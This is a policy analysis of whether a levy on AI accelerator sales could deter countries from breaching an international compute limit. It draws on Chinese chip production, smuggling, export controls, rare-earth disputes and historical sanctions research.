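The levy has a narrow base because it applies only to chip purchases, while Nordhaus's tariff applies to all of an outsider's exports to members. A country would have to buy a million accelerators every year for a 25 percent levy to cost it $10 billion. In Nordhaus's model, a 2 percent tariff costs the United States that much. A country that already had enough chips would pay nothing under the levy.

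### When a levy becomes a ban

Members could set a much higher rate, but the buyer would then order fewer chips. The table below shows what the levy would cost the buyer, using the invented demand from the earlier example for an order ten times as large. The cost is the tax plus the benefit the buyer would have got from the chips it no longer orders, minus the price it would have paid for them.

| Levy | Chips bought | Tax paid | Benefit lost | Total cost to the buyer |
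|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 75,000 | $750 million | $125 million | $875 million |
| 50% | 50,000 | $1 billion | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| 75% | 25,000 | $750 million | $1.125 billion | $1.875 billion |
| 100% | 0 | – | $2 billion | $2 billion |

At a rate of 100 percent, the buyer stops buying chips. The levy is then in effect a ban, and raising it further can't hurt the buyer any more. If breaking the limit is worth more to a country than all the imported chips it would lose, no rate will deter it.

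Raising the rate would also price out the least dangerous buyers first. A university might cancel its order at 30 percent, while a military laboratory might still buy at 300 percent.

The seller could also absorb part of the levy. The example assumes the price before tax stays at $40,000, but Nvidia keeps about 75 percent of its revenue after production costs. With a 50 percent levy, it could cut the price to $26,667, still far more than the $10,000 the chip cost to make, and the buyer would still pay $40,000 in total. Nvidia has little reason to do this while other customers are waiting for chips, but it might if demand weakened.

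A country that pays the levy may still get less computing for its money. With a fixed budget, it would buy 20 percent fewer new chips under a 25 percent levy. In Gan's model, quadrupling the computing used for research only doubles the speed of research, so if the country had no other chips, the levy would slow its research by about 11 percent. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the rate quoted earlier, they would make up for the missing chips in less than three months.

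### How buyers have responded to higher prices

A memory shortage has recently made AI servers more expensive. In August 2026, server makers told some of Nvidia's biggest customers that prices would rise from early 2027, in many cases by more than 15 percent (Ford and King, *Nvidia customers notified about AI-related price hikes above 15%*, 2026). The increases will reach every buyer, including Europe's planned "AI gigafactories", according to The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026).

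These price rises have not caused an obvious fall in demand. In October the market-research firm TrendForce raised its forecast for 2027 growth in capital spending at nine large cloud companies from 50 percent to 60 percent. It now expects them to spend more than $1.5 trillion that year, up from $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If buyers were about to cut their orders by more than prices had risen, the forecast should have gone down. But part of the increase may reflect higher prices, and fast-growing demand could hide orders lost to those prices.

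Supply currently seems to limit purchases more than price does. Ford and King write that Nvidia can charge tens of thousands of dollars a chip because its manufacturer still can't meet demand. When Microsoft lowered its spending forecast for 2026 by $5 billion, it blamed late deliveries, according to Fitzgerald. A levy might discourage some buyers without changing the number of chips sold, because others would take their place. A levy on outsiders would still be useful if the buyers who replaced them were in member countries.

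Cloud companies have also passed on some of the cost, as they probably would with a levy. Liu found in *Why GPU Server Prices Are Unpredictable* that many have raised prices for the AI developers who rent their servers.

Buyers may become more sensitive to price as their money runs short. The four large cloud companies that Fitzgerald follows had $62 billion left after capital spending in the latest twelve months, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in during the latest quarter. But Epoch AI concluded in its August study of Anthropic that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more computing.

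The shortage is an imperfect guide to what a levy would do. Everyone is paying more for servers, so no company falls behind its rivals by paying more. A levy on outsiders would put them at a disadvantage, which could persuade some to stop competing. There is also no comparable evidence on how governments that buy chips for security reasons would respond.

### Would dearer chips make developers safer?

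Outsiders that paid the levy would keep developing AI with more expensive computing, and might build less capable systems or do less to make them safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice by having developers buy computing and divide it between performance and safety.

A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of everyone's total performance. The winner gets a prize unless there is a disaster, which hurts all the developers. For each developer,

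performance = B × (computing spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (computing spent on safety)^α / performance^θ

Safety here means the odds against causing a disaster, so a value of 9 means a 90 percent chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at improving safety and performance, and α and β measure how quickly each improves with more computing. The last number, θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable.

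If the developers are identical, a higher price for computing makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so this threshold is 1, and cheaper computing lets every developer use four times as much for each purpose. If θ is 2, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall from 9 to 4.5 and the chance of avoiding one falls from 90 to 82 percent, so higher prices would help. If θ is 0, the odds rise from 9 to 18 and the chance rises to 95 percent, so higher prices would do harm.

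Jensen and colleagues do not estimate θ. People who want a compute limit generally believe that more capable systems are much harder to make safe, which implies a high θ. If they are right, a levy would reduce the danger even from developers who paid it.

A levy on outsiders would also make computing cheaper for members than for their rivals. In the model, a large enough price advantage for one developer makes a disaster very unlikely, because its rivals can no longer compete and it can concentrate on safety, but a small advantage can make a disaster more likely. Giving the more cautious developer a discount usually reduces the risk if it is much more cautious than its rival, but often increases the risk if it is only slightly more cautious. These results are for discounts, whereas a levy would raise the outsiders' price without lowering anyone else's. Starting from equal prices, a discount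 for one developer reduces safety unless θ is low, which suggests that an extra charge for one developer would usually increase safety.

Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, and did not prove that they hold in general. The developers in the model also can't leave the race, so the model can't be used to test whether a levy would persuade an outsider to give up frontier training and join the agreement.

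### Small states, companies and major powers

A modest levy could be enough for a small state without frontier developers, because it has little to gain from breaking the limit. If it wanted 10,000 chips for hospitals, universities and businesses, a 25 percent levy would cost it $100 million.

The calculation changes if a foreign developer wants to move to a small state. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of servers needs about $30 billion of computing hardware, so a 25 percent levy on that hardware would cost $7.5 billion per gigawatt. The move is worthwhile only if the company and the host government together expect to gain more than that. Electricity also limits how much a small state could host. Thirty gigawatts would take about half of France's generating capacity and 90 percent of Britain's, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Such countries could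 still power a few gigawatt-sized sites.

A company compares the levy with the extra profit it expects from breaking the limit. If it needs 100,000 chips at $40,000 each and expects to make an extra $5 billion, it will pay any levy below 125 percent. The profits from being at the frontier could be much larger than $5 billion. By Epoch AI's estimate, the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn only about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, though the two groups also differ in their customers and markets.

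A tax on rented computing could cost a leading developer more than a single levy on 100,000 chips. Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of one xAI data centre and part of another, clawdbytes (2026) reports. A 50 percent tax on that rent would be up to $7.5 billion a year. A company that was catching up would owe much less. MiniMax, a Chinese developer that rents all its research computing, spent $141 million on it in a year, so it would have owed about $70 million. Denain and Wu point out that followers can save money by learning from the leaders what works. The companies furthest behind might therefore pay the least tax.

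A moderate levy would do little to deter a major power. While Nvidia's shipments to China are stopped, members would have almost nothing to tax there. Suppose that China bought 100,000 accelerators and valued strategic control at $1 trillion. Without a levy, deterring China from breaching the limit would require a 31.82 percent chance of discovery. A 25 percent levy, charged if the other members discovered a breach, would lower that to 31.76 percent. If China bought a million accelerators, the levy would lower it to 31.3 percent.

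## Could a defector do without the taxed chips?

A tax affects only the chips a country has to buy from members. A government that wanted to break a compute limit could use chips it already owned, make its own, rent or smuggle others, or find ways to train the same model with less computing. China already does all of these to some extent.

### Chips already installed

At the end of 2025 the world's AI chips had the computing capacity of about 20.2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI data that Koopmanschap and Barten cite in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026). In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a chip that performs 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

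The table shows who owned this capacity. Google's total and the Chinese share come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and the second and third rows follow by subtraction.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5 million | 25% |
| Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 9.3 million | 46% |
| Other companies that Epoch AI could identify | 1.4 million | 7% |
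| Chinese companies | 1.1 million | Just over 5% |
| Everyone else, including unknown owners | 3.4 million | 17% |

The five largest American owners held 71 percent of the total, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The count leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. A newer Epoch AI count, based on where the chips ended up instead of who owns them, puts 72 percent of the computing capacity added since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

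A tax on new sales would not apply to chips already sold, and a country that left an agreement could keep using them for a few years. Most of them are nearly new, because the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*).

Suppose chips last four years and a country's computing capacity has grown at the world rate. Chips more than three years old would provide only about 2 percent of that capacity, so the country could go a year without buying chips and lose only that much. If its capacity had only doubled each year, it would lose about 7 percent. In Gan's main example, the other side has at most 12 months to answer a breach, and less than six months once the pause has lasted two years.

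A defector that could not buy the taxed chips would lose ground faster if other countries kept buying them. Plan A would let members expand quickly, so the defector would soon fall behind. The Scher draft would stop most of that growth, so the defector would keep nearly all of its relative strength.

The stricter the limit, the more easily a defector could break it with chips already installed. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye used satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that one of China's largest AI sites has a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000. If its chips ran as efficiently as Scher and colleagues assume for H100s, the site could reach their ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in less than four hours. It would need nearly five months to reach a ceiling a thousand times higher.

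A government could also move chips from other work to training. According to *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Much of the remaining AI compute ran advertising systems, search features and services for cloud customers.

The deposits described earlier would put a price on installed chips, but only on those that members can find. Epoch AI has located the buildings that house about 15 percent of the world total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably detect sites above about 10,000 H100-equivalents but may miss smaller ones. They think finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to fail as a breach requires less computing.

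### Chips made in China

China is the only country outside the American-led supply chain that makes AI chips in large numbers. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 1.5 million this year, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Huawei will therefore produce roughly 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia.

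That is a small number of chips for a company competing with Nvidia, but it would give a country trying to break a compute limit a lot of computing power. At half an H100 each, 1.5 million chips would add 750,000 H100-equivalents in a year, about two-thirds of what Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025. Members of an agreement could not tax any of these chips.

Manufacturing holds Huawei back more than design. Its partner SMIC can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC, because export controls keep the most advanced lithography machines out of China. Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese-made replacements until after 2030. Huawei plans to make its chips larger and to link as many as 8,192 of them in one system. It also plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, but Nvidia will reportedly do so in 2028. Somala and Bye conclude that Huawei will probably remain about four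 years behind until 2030, in both the speed of its chips and the total capacity it produces.

Memory is harder to judge. According to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), Huawei is developing its own, which would make it less dependent on the South Korean and American firms that dominate the market. If Huawei can't make enough, members could still limit Chinese chip production by taxing or withholding memory.

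In September 2026 Huawei also brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by nine months, but it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

*Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates what faster or slower growth in Chinese chip production would mean for American controls. The table gives its projections for 2030. Each figure is the computing installed in the United States divided by the computing available to Chinese firms, including what they rent.

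| American policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| China may rent through large American cloud companies | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls on chips, smuggling and rental | 17 | 5 |

Strict controls more than triple the American advantage if Chinese production grows slowly, but increase it by only about two-thirds if production grows quickly. A moderate tax would resemble the looser policy, because Chinese firms could still get American computing at a higher price.

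### Rented and smuggled computing

The November 2026 rule is meant to stop the renting of Nvidia chips abroad. This practice attracted attention in Washington after the Chinese developer Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model (Stanciuc, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, 2026).

Renting computing is a poor substitute for owning chips if a government plans to breach the limit, because the data centre's owner can cut off its access. If the data centre is in a member country, access can end on the day the other members discover the breach. A country that rents all its computing is therefore easier to deter than one that owns the same number of chips. Members might prefer to rent computing to outsiders cheaply while taxing chip sales heavily, so that fewer chips leave their control.

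Smuggled chips, by contrast, stay with the buyer. Epoch AI cites an estimate by Grunewald and Fist that smugglers brought more than 100,000 Nvidia chips into China in 2024, though the number is very uncertain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives a much larger estimate of more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China. At typical data centre electricity use per chip, that would be 1 to 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Smugglers may have brought in about as much computing capacity as Epoch AI counted for all Chinese companies at the end of 2025.

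Even so, it would be a small fraction of what American companies own. Epoch AI thought in April that smuggling was unlikely to close much of the gap. But a country doesn't need to match the United States to exceed a limit on training compute.

Enforcement has also been slow. According to Rhodium Group, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies to its trade blacklist on 23 November 2026, about two years after it began looking into Megaspeed. This delay is longer than any response window in Gan's main example.

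A levy would create less incentive to smuggle than a ban does. With a 25 percent levy on a $40,000 chip, a buyer saves at most $10,000 by going to a smuggler. Smugglers have no legal price to compete with under a ban, so they can charge whatever buyers will pay.

### Better algorithms

A developer with too few chips can wait for better training methods. Scher and colleagues use a 2025 estimate that the computing needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a country with a fifth of the computing it needs for a particular model could train that model after about 18 months without adding a chip. A country with a seventeenth would have to wait about two years and seven months.

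These delays are longer than the response windows in Gan's model, so better algorithms alone would not come soon enough for a country that needed to win quickly. But the delays are much shorter than Scher and colleagues' halt, which could last decades. Algorithms might also improve faster than before. If they improved tenfold each year, the 18-month delay would shrink to a little over eight months. AI systems that design their successors might make that rate possible. Rhodium Group writes that systems can't yet do this without human help but may be getting close.

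The threefold average may not apply equally to everyone. Gundlach and colleagues found in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much of the past improvement came from methods whose advantage grows with the amount of computing power used, and that progress for small models had been far slower than earlier estimates implied. If future methods follow the same pattern, a country short of chips would gain less from them than better-supplied rivals.

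Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that improvements of this kind have made the idea of a permanent hardware chokepoint outdated. Its main example is DeepSeek, which released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors by managing memory better and using synthetic data. But DeepSeek trained its V3 model on imported Nvidia chips, so the example shows only that better methods can get more out of such chips, not that they can replace them.

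The Scher draft's restrictions on algorithm research would not bind a country outside the agreement, but that country would have fewer foreign discoveries to copy if researchers in member countries stopped making them.

### What export controls have done since 2022

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China's response is the best available evidence of how a large country adapts when it can't freely buy such chips, although a ban puts more pressure on buyers than a tax would.

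The controls may have slowed Chinese developers. China's share of the computing power counted in Epoch AI's ownership data has fallen over time. The Horinger site has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In late November 2026, Ahmed wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind their competitors. He cited export controls, the immaturity of Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

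Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* attributes the shortage of computing power at Chinese laboratories to limited capital as well as export controls. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone.

The other reading is that the controls pushed China to find substitutes sooner. Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing in China within about a year, after tighter American rules interrupted Nvidia's sales there. This comparison uses the chips' rated speeds, so it may overstate Huawei's lead. Jensen Huang and others in the industry argue that further tightening would speed up Chinese self-reliance, and that continued sales would keep China dependent on American technology.

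But selling more chips might not preserve that dependence. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expects chip exports to do little to slow China's efforts to make its own. China made chip self-sufficiency a national goal in 2015, seven years before the US export controls, and it has limited purchases of American chips even when the US allowed them.

Both readings can be true, because the controls could leave China with less computing today and more factories in 2030. Nobody can observe how Chinese industry would have developed without them, so the size of either effect is uncertain.

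The gap between Chinese and American models is smaller than the gap in computing would suggest. Rhodium Group puts the American advantage in computing at about six to one in 2027 if Washington does not tighten enforcement. With threefold yearly progress in algorithms, a shortage of that size would by itself put Chinese developers about 20 months behind, more than twice the nine months that Ahmed mentions. The comparison is rough because national totals don't show how much computing each developer uses, but it suggests that Chinese developers make up for some of the shortage in other ways, such as learning from American models.

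IFP estimates that if Chinese laboratories could buy Nvidia's older Hopper chips, they could build training systems as powerful as American ones for about 50 percent more. IFP expects the Chinese government to cover at least part of the difference. The government might also cover at least part of a 50 percent levy.

### Why chokepoints lose their force

In *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), the economists Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain that a country that controls an input can make a buyer meet its demands only if losing the input would be worse for the buyer than obeying. The country's power therefore depends on how good the buyer's alternatives are.

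This power falls sharply once a modest alternative exists. Clayton and colleagues argue that a supplier with 95 percent of a market has far more power than one with 85 percent. A rival's growth from 1 to 10 percent of the market reduces that power more than its later growth does.

A simplified version of the mathematics shows why. Let s be the suppliers' share of a country's spending on an input. Suppose, for illustration, that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between suppliers, is 3. If the suppliers cut the country off, the cost of getting the same benefit from the input rises to

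1 / √(1 − s)

times its previous level. At 95 percent, this is 1 divided by the square root of 0.05, or about 4.5. If the suppliers instead impose a levy at a rate of t, the cost rises to

1 / √(s / (1 + t)² + 1 − s)

times its previous level.

| Members' share of supply | Cost after a ban | Cost after a 25% levy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 times as high | 25% higher |
| 95% | 4.5 times as high | 23% higher |
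| 90% | 3.2 times as high | 22% higher |
| 85% | 2.6 times as high | 20% higher |
| 50% | 1.4 times as high | 10% higher |

When members' share falls from 99 to 90 percent, a ban loses most of its force but a 25 percent levy loses little. A moderate levy is less vulnerable to new suppliers because it was weak from the start. If members raised the rate enough to threaten a major power, the levy would become vulnerable to them, as a ban is.

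The formula assumes that other suppliers can meet the extra demand without raising their prices. Huawei can't do that at present, so a ban would hurt China more in the short run than the last row suggests. But in the longer run, high prices and unmet demand encourage Huawei to expand.

Using the threat speeds up the search for alternatives. After Western countries imposed sanctions over Crimea in 2014, Russia built its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the much larger financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. They also used language models to analyse earnings calls and analysts' reports, and found that Chinese firms had responded to American chip controls by doing more research and development at home.

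Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model this in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (2026). Countries know that a dominant supplier may pressure them later, so they first subsidise alternatives at home or restrict imports. Each country that withdraws makes the shared system less valuable to the rest, which encourages more of them to leave. In the simplest version, every country ends up relying entirely on its own supplier, and all of them are worse off than if nobody had used coercion or prepared against it.

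The dominant supplier can keep more of its power by committing to limit its demands, for example by accepting the rules of an international organisation, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. For a chip tax, this favours writing a maximum rate into a treaty and clearly promising that any country can avoid the tax by complying with the compute limit. Members would also have to avoid using the same tax to win concessions on other matters.

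Clayton and colleagues add that a threat is stronger when it covers several inputs. Members could combine the levy with restrictions on memory, chipmaking equipment and rented computing, so that an outsider would have to replace all of them. But a wider threat would also give a country more reason to prepare for it.

### How long a levy could last

A levy would be most effective against China before about 2030, while Chinese factories still lack advanced lithography machines. But most of this period might pass before a treaty takes effect. In Plan A's scenario, the deal comes in 2029 and the pause in 2035. By then China could have had several years to expand production with its own machines. It could also stockpile foreign chips during the negotiations, before any levy took effect.

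The Chinese company Huawei is already looking for customers in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt, The Straits Times reports. If China stayed outside the agreement, those sales could eventually let smaller countries avoid the levy. But if China joined, as both detailed proposals assume, and taxed its chip exports, including Huawei's, at the same rate, those countries would have almost nowhere else to buy advanced chips. The levy could then remain effective until another country learned to make them.

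## Would the countries that control the chips carry out the threat?

Even a levy that no country could avoid would deter a breach only if other members were willing to collect it. By collecting it, they could lose sales, provoke retaliation or damage an alliance. The hardest case is the United States, which would be the main collector and is one of the two countries with the most to gain from breaking the limit.

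### If the United States broke the limit

American companies design most AI chips, and five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. If the United States broke the limit, it would owe most of the levy to itself. Suppose its companies bought a million accelerators at $40,000 each and the government charged them a 25 percent levy. The companies would pay the government $10 billion, so the country as a whole would lose almost nothing. The government could then return the money to the companies as subsidies.

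A real penalty would have to come from the other countries in the supply chain: Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, and Japan, which supplies chipmaking equipment and materials. If Taiwan and South Korea stopped delivering processors and memory, American companies could build few new AI chips for several years. That threat would be far more serious than general tariffs, which in Böhringer and Rutherford's study could not force the United States back into the Paris Agreement.

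A tax would be harder to target than a ban. TSMC sells processors to Nvidia, which sells finished accelerators worldwide, so a Taiwanese tax would also affect buyers in countries that were complying with the agreement unless they got refunds. The tax rate would also have to be high. If TSMC charged $4,000 for a processor, a figure invented for illustration, Taiwan would have to tax it at 250 percent to add $10,000 to the price of an accelerator. A 25 percent tax on the finished accelerator would add the same amount.

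The larger problem is that all four might be unwilling to punish the United States, because they depend on it for their security. American troops are stationed in Japan and South Korea, the Netherlands belongs to NATO, and Taiwan buys American weapons and hopes for American help if China attacks. Taiwan's government would risk the island's survival to punish a breach of an AI treaty. TSMC would also lose most of its business, since customers in North America provided about three-quarters of its revenue in 2025. Washington could retaliate by cutting off chipmaking supplies, because chip factories everywhere use American software and equipment, and ASML makes part of its machines' light source in San Diego.

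So far these countries have used their position to support American policy. Japan and the Netherlands joined the American-led chip controls on China, as the political scientist Daniel Drezner notes in EconoFact's *Economic Sanctions as a Foreign Policy Tool* (2024). Chatham House argues that controls on AI infrastructure work only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them.

Weaker countries sometimes sanction stronger ones, but the four economies together are less than a third the size of America's. They would probably be much more willing to help the United States tax other countries than to tax the United States itself. China is the country most likely to impose a trade penalty on the United States, and it has already done so.

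### China's rare-earth controls

China refines about 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in the strong magnets inside cars, missiles and chipmaking machines. In April 2025, after President Trump sharply raised tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven of these metals and for magnets containing them. Ford ran short of magnets and closed a Chicago car plant for a week in May.

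The two governments reached a deal in June. China agreed to speed up licences, and the United States lifted several restrictions of its own, including one on chip-design software. When Washington let Nvidia resume sales of its H20 chip to China in July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the decision to the agreement on magnets.

A second dispute began that autumn when the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. China responded in October with much broader controls, which would have covered foreign goods containing even traces of Chinese rare earths. Companies wanting the metals for advanced chips would have needed case-by-case approval. Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of the month he met Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side suspended its new controls for a year.

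In November 2026 the US government was more willing to risk a reaction from China. ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026) reports that it announced the rule on remote access to American chips in the same week that Trump was due to visit China, and that officials prepared for a Chinese response. But Trump also defended the Commerce Department's delay in acting against Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips, saying that acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China". The department blacklisted Megaspeed the following Monday.

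These episodes suggest that China can make Washington trade away some controls and delay others, though it can't prevent all of them. China would probably respond the same way to a levy for breaching a compute limit. Other members would be exposed too, because Japanese and European manufacturers also need Chinese rare earths.

The same power could help enforce an agreement between the two countries. If the United States broke the limit, China could withhold rare earths, and the shortage would affect American factories within weeks. This threat is more believable than a Taiwanese or South Korean one because China doesn't depend on American protection. However, a cutoff would hurt car makers sooner than data centres, and the threat will weaken as other countries build their own refineries.

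### How often sanctions work

The best-known historical evidence comes from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007). They studied 174 sanctions episodes that began between 1914 and 2000, and counted 204 observations because some episodes had several targets or phases. For each observation, they scored the outcome and the contribution of sanctions from 1 to 4, then multiplied the two scores. They counted a result of 9 or more as a success, so sanctions could count as successful if they made a modest contribution to a goal that the sanctioning country only partly achieved.

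By this fairly generous standard, 34 percent of sanctions succeeded. The table shows how the rate varied.

| Type of case | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Modest change of policy, such as freeing a political prisoner | 51% |
| Weakening an adversary's military potential | 31% |
| Other major change of policy | 30% |
| Earlier relations were cordial | 46% |
| Earlier relations were neutral | 33% |
| Earlier relations were antagonistic | 19% |
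| Target was a democracy | 47% |
| Target was an autocracy | 28% |

Forcing a powerful country to give up frontier training would mean a major change in its policy and might also weaken its military potential. If the target were China, it would also be an autocracy and a rival. In seven of the nine cases where sanctions had some success against an antagonistic target, the side imposing them also used or threatened force.

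The cost to the target matters too. Excluding Iraq, where the losses were exceptional, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 percent of its annual output and failed ones cost 1.6 percent. China's output is roughly $20 trillion a year, so a loss of 3.3 percent would be about $660 billion. A 25 percent levy on a million accelerators would cost China $10 billion, or 0.05 percent of its output.

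Critics think even the 34 percent figure is too high. In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes among 115 cases in an earlier edition of the study. He concluded that force had settled 18, 8 showed no evidence of the claimed concessions, 6 were not economic sanctions, and 3 were unclear, which left five successes, or about 4 percent of all cases. Pape argues that nationalism makes people willing to endure hardship, while governments find substitutes or shift the economic burden onto their opponents. In *Revisiting "Economic Sanctions Reconsidered"*, Drury (1998) applied a different statistical method to the same data and found problems that significantly affected the study's policy recommendations.

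Pape's test is strict because he wanted to know what sanctions achieve without force, so it suits a levy that has to hold an agreement together by itself. The broader count may be a better guide for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which backs economic pressure with sabotage and military strikes.

### Threats work better, except between rivals

Counting only the sanctions that governments impose may understate how effective sanctions are, because a government that would rather concede than endure them has good reason to concede before they start. Drezner (2003) therefore argues in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* that most successes should come at the threat stage. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 of 100 threatened governments concede at once and 10 of the other 40 concede after sanctions begin. Imposed sanctions then succeed 25 percent of the time, but the policy as a whole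 succeeds 70 percent of the time.

Drezner found strong support for this in data on economic and regulatory disputes. A compute limit is partly regulatory, but it also affects national security, where governments may be less willing to give way. According to *Using the Carrot as the Stick*, a study of American aid and sanctions, governments are more likely to give in when the threatened sanctions are credible and costly. A moderate chip levy on a major power would cost it little, and if that power were the United States, the threat would be hard to believe.

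Rivals have another reason to resist, because they expect the other side to use any concession against them later. Hufbauer and colleagues cite Drezner's argument that an ally can give way on one issue without much fear of being weaker in the next dispute. In 1991 the United States held back $10 billion in loan guarantees to make Israel stop building new settlements in the occupied territories, and a new Israeli government agreed to a freeze the following year. Sanctions on Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in 1990 cost it about half of its pre-war output, but it did not withdraw until an American-led coalition attacked.

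China and the United States expect many more disputes, including over Taiwan. Each could fear that giving up frontier training under pressure would leave it weaker in all those disputes. A levy might work better on American allies with AI ambitions, such as Britain, France or Japan. They are also less likely to gain a decisive lead by breaking the limit.

China's response to the current chip controls is an imperfect guide to how it would respond to a levy. Drezner calls the controls an example of sanctions that make no real demand, so China could not end them by changing its policy. A levy would end when China complied with the compute limit, which might make concessions easier, provided China believed Washington would lift the levy as promised.

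### Pressure at home

Governments often weaken their own sanctions. In 1988 the Reagan administration imposed sanctions on Panama in stages to force out its ruler, Manuel Noriega, then added exemptions to spare the Panamanian economy. The sanctions failed, and the United States invaded the next year. Hufbauer and colleagues conclude that governments should impose sanctions quickly and at full strength, because a gradual approach gives the target time to adjust. Their conclusion is a reason to doubt a levy that starts low and rises as more countries join.

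The agency that collects a levy may not want to enforce it. ChinaTechNews reports that the Commerce Department resisted the November 2026 chip rule for some time, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer pushed for it. The department eventually said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. Trump said that either Bessent or Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted friendly relations with China and the other wanted a confrontation.

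Chipmakers have strong reasons to lobby against a levy, though how strong depends on who would pay it. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of Hopper sales to China in its third quarter equalled only about 2 percent of its data-centre revenue, and it could sell scarce chips elsewhere. A levy on the United States would fall on its most important customers. AI companies would lobby too. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the Scher draft, expects companies outside the agreement to oppose joining because they could make huge profits by pushing close to superintelligence. It also expects companies in prospective member countries to complain about competing with them.

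At present, losing this revenue would barely affect the US Treasury. It could have collected at most $600 million on those Hopper sales, about 0.05 percent of the federal government's quarterly revenue. But a 25 percent levy on all of Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise about $108 billion a year, or roughly 2 percent of federal revenue. A government earning that much from countries outside the agreement would have less reason to want them to join.

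### Making the threat harder to abandon

Members could write the levy into law in advance, so that it starts automatically when inspectors report a breach. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar trigger. After a complaint of serious non-compliance, United Nations sanctions would return within 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, though Russia and China refused to recognise them.

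A trigger can get around a veto, but it can't make governments enforce the result. National laws often contain escape clauses too. A 1996 American law set penalties for foreign companies that invested in Iranian oil and gas, but Washington waived them for European firms. It could just as easily waive a levy on its own companies.

The deposits described earlier would rely less on later decisions, but they would have to be large. A government that valued strategic control at $1 trillion would have to deposit at least $175 billion. Sums of this size have a precedent, since Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves in 2022.

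Even then, the holder may hesitate to use the money. In December 2025 EU leaders chose to borrow €90 billion for Ukraine instead of using the Russian reserves, most of which were in Belgium. The Belgian government feared legal claims and Russian retaliation. A compute treaty could reduce the legal risk by stating when a country forfeits its deposit, but it would still need a holder that neither Washington nor Beijing could intimidate. Dollar deposits would be a poor choice because the United States can block dollar payments by banks almost anywhere.

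The countries along the supply chain could also each collect part of the tax. Suppose they charged $10,000 on every accelerator and refunded it to buyers in countries that complied. The United States might collect $4,000, and Taiwan and South Korea $3,000 each. If the United States broke the limit and stopped charging its own companies, Taiwan and South Korea could still keep their combined $6,000, a 15 percent levy.

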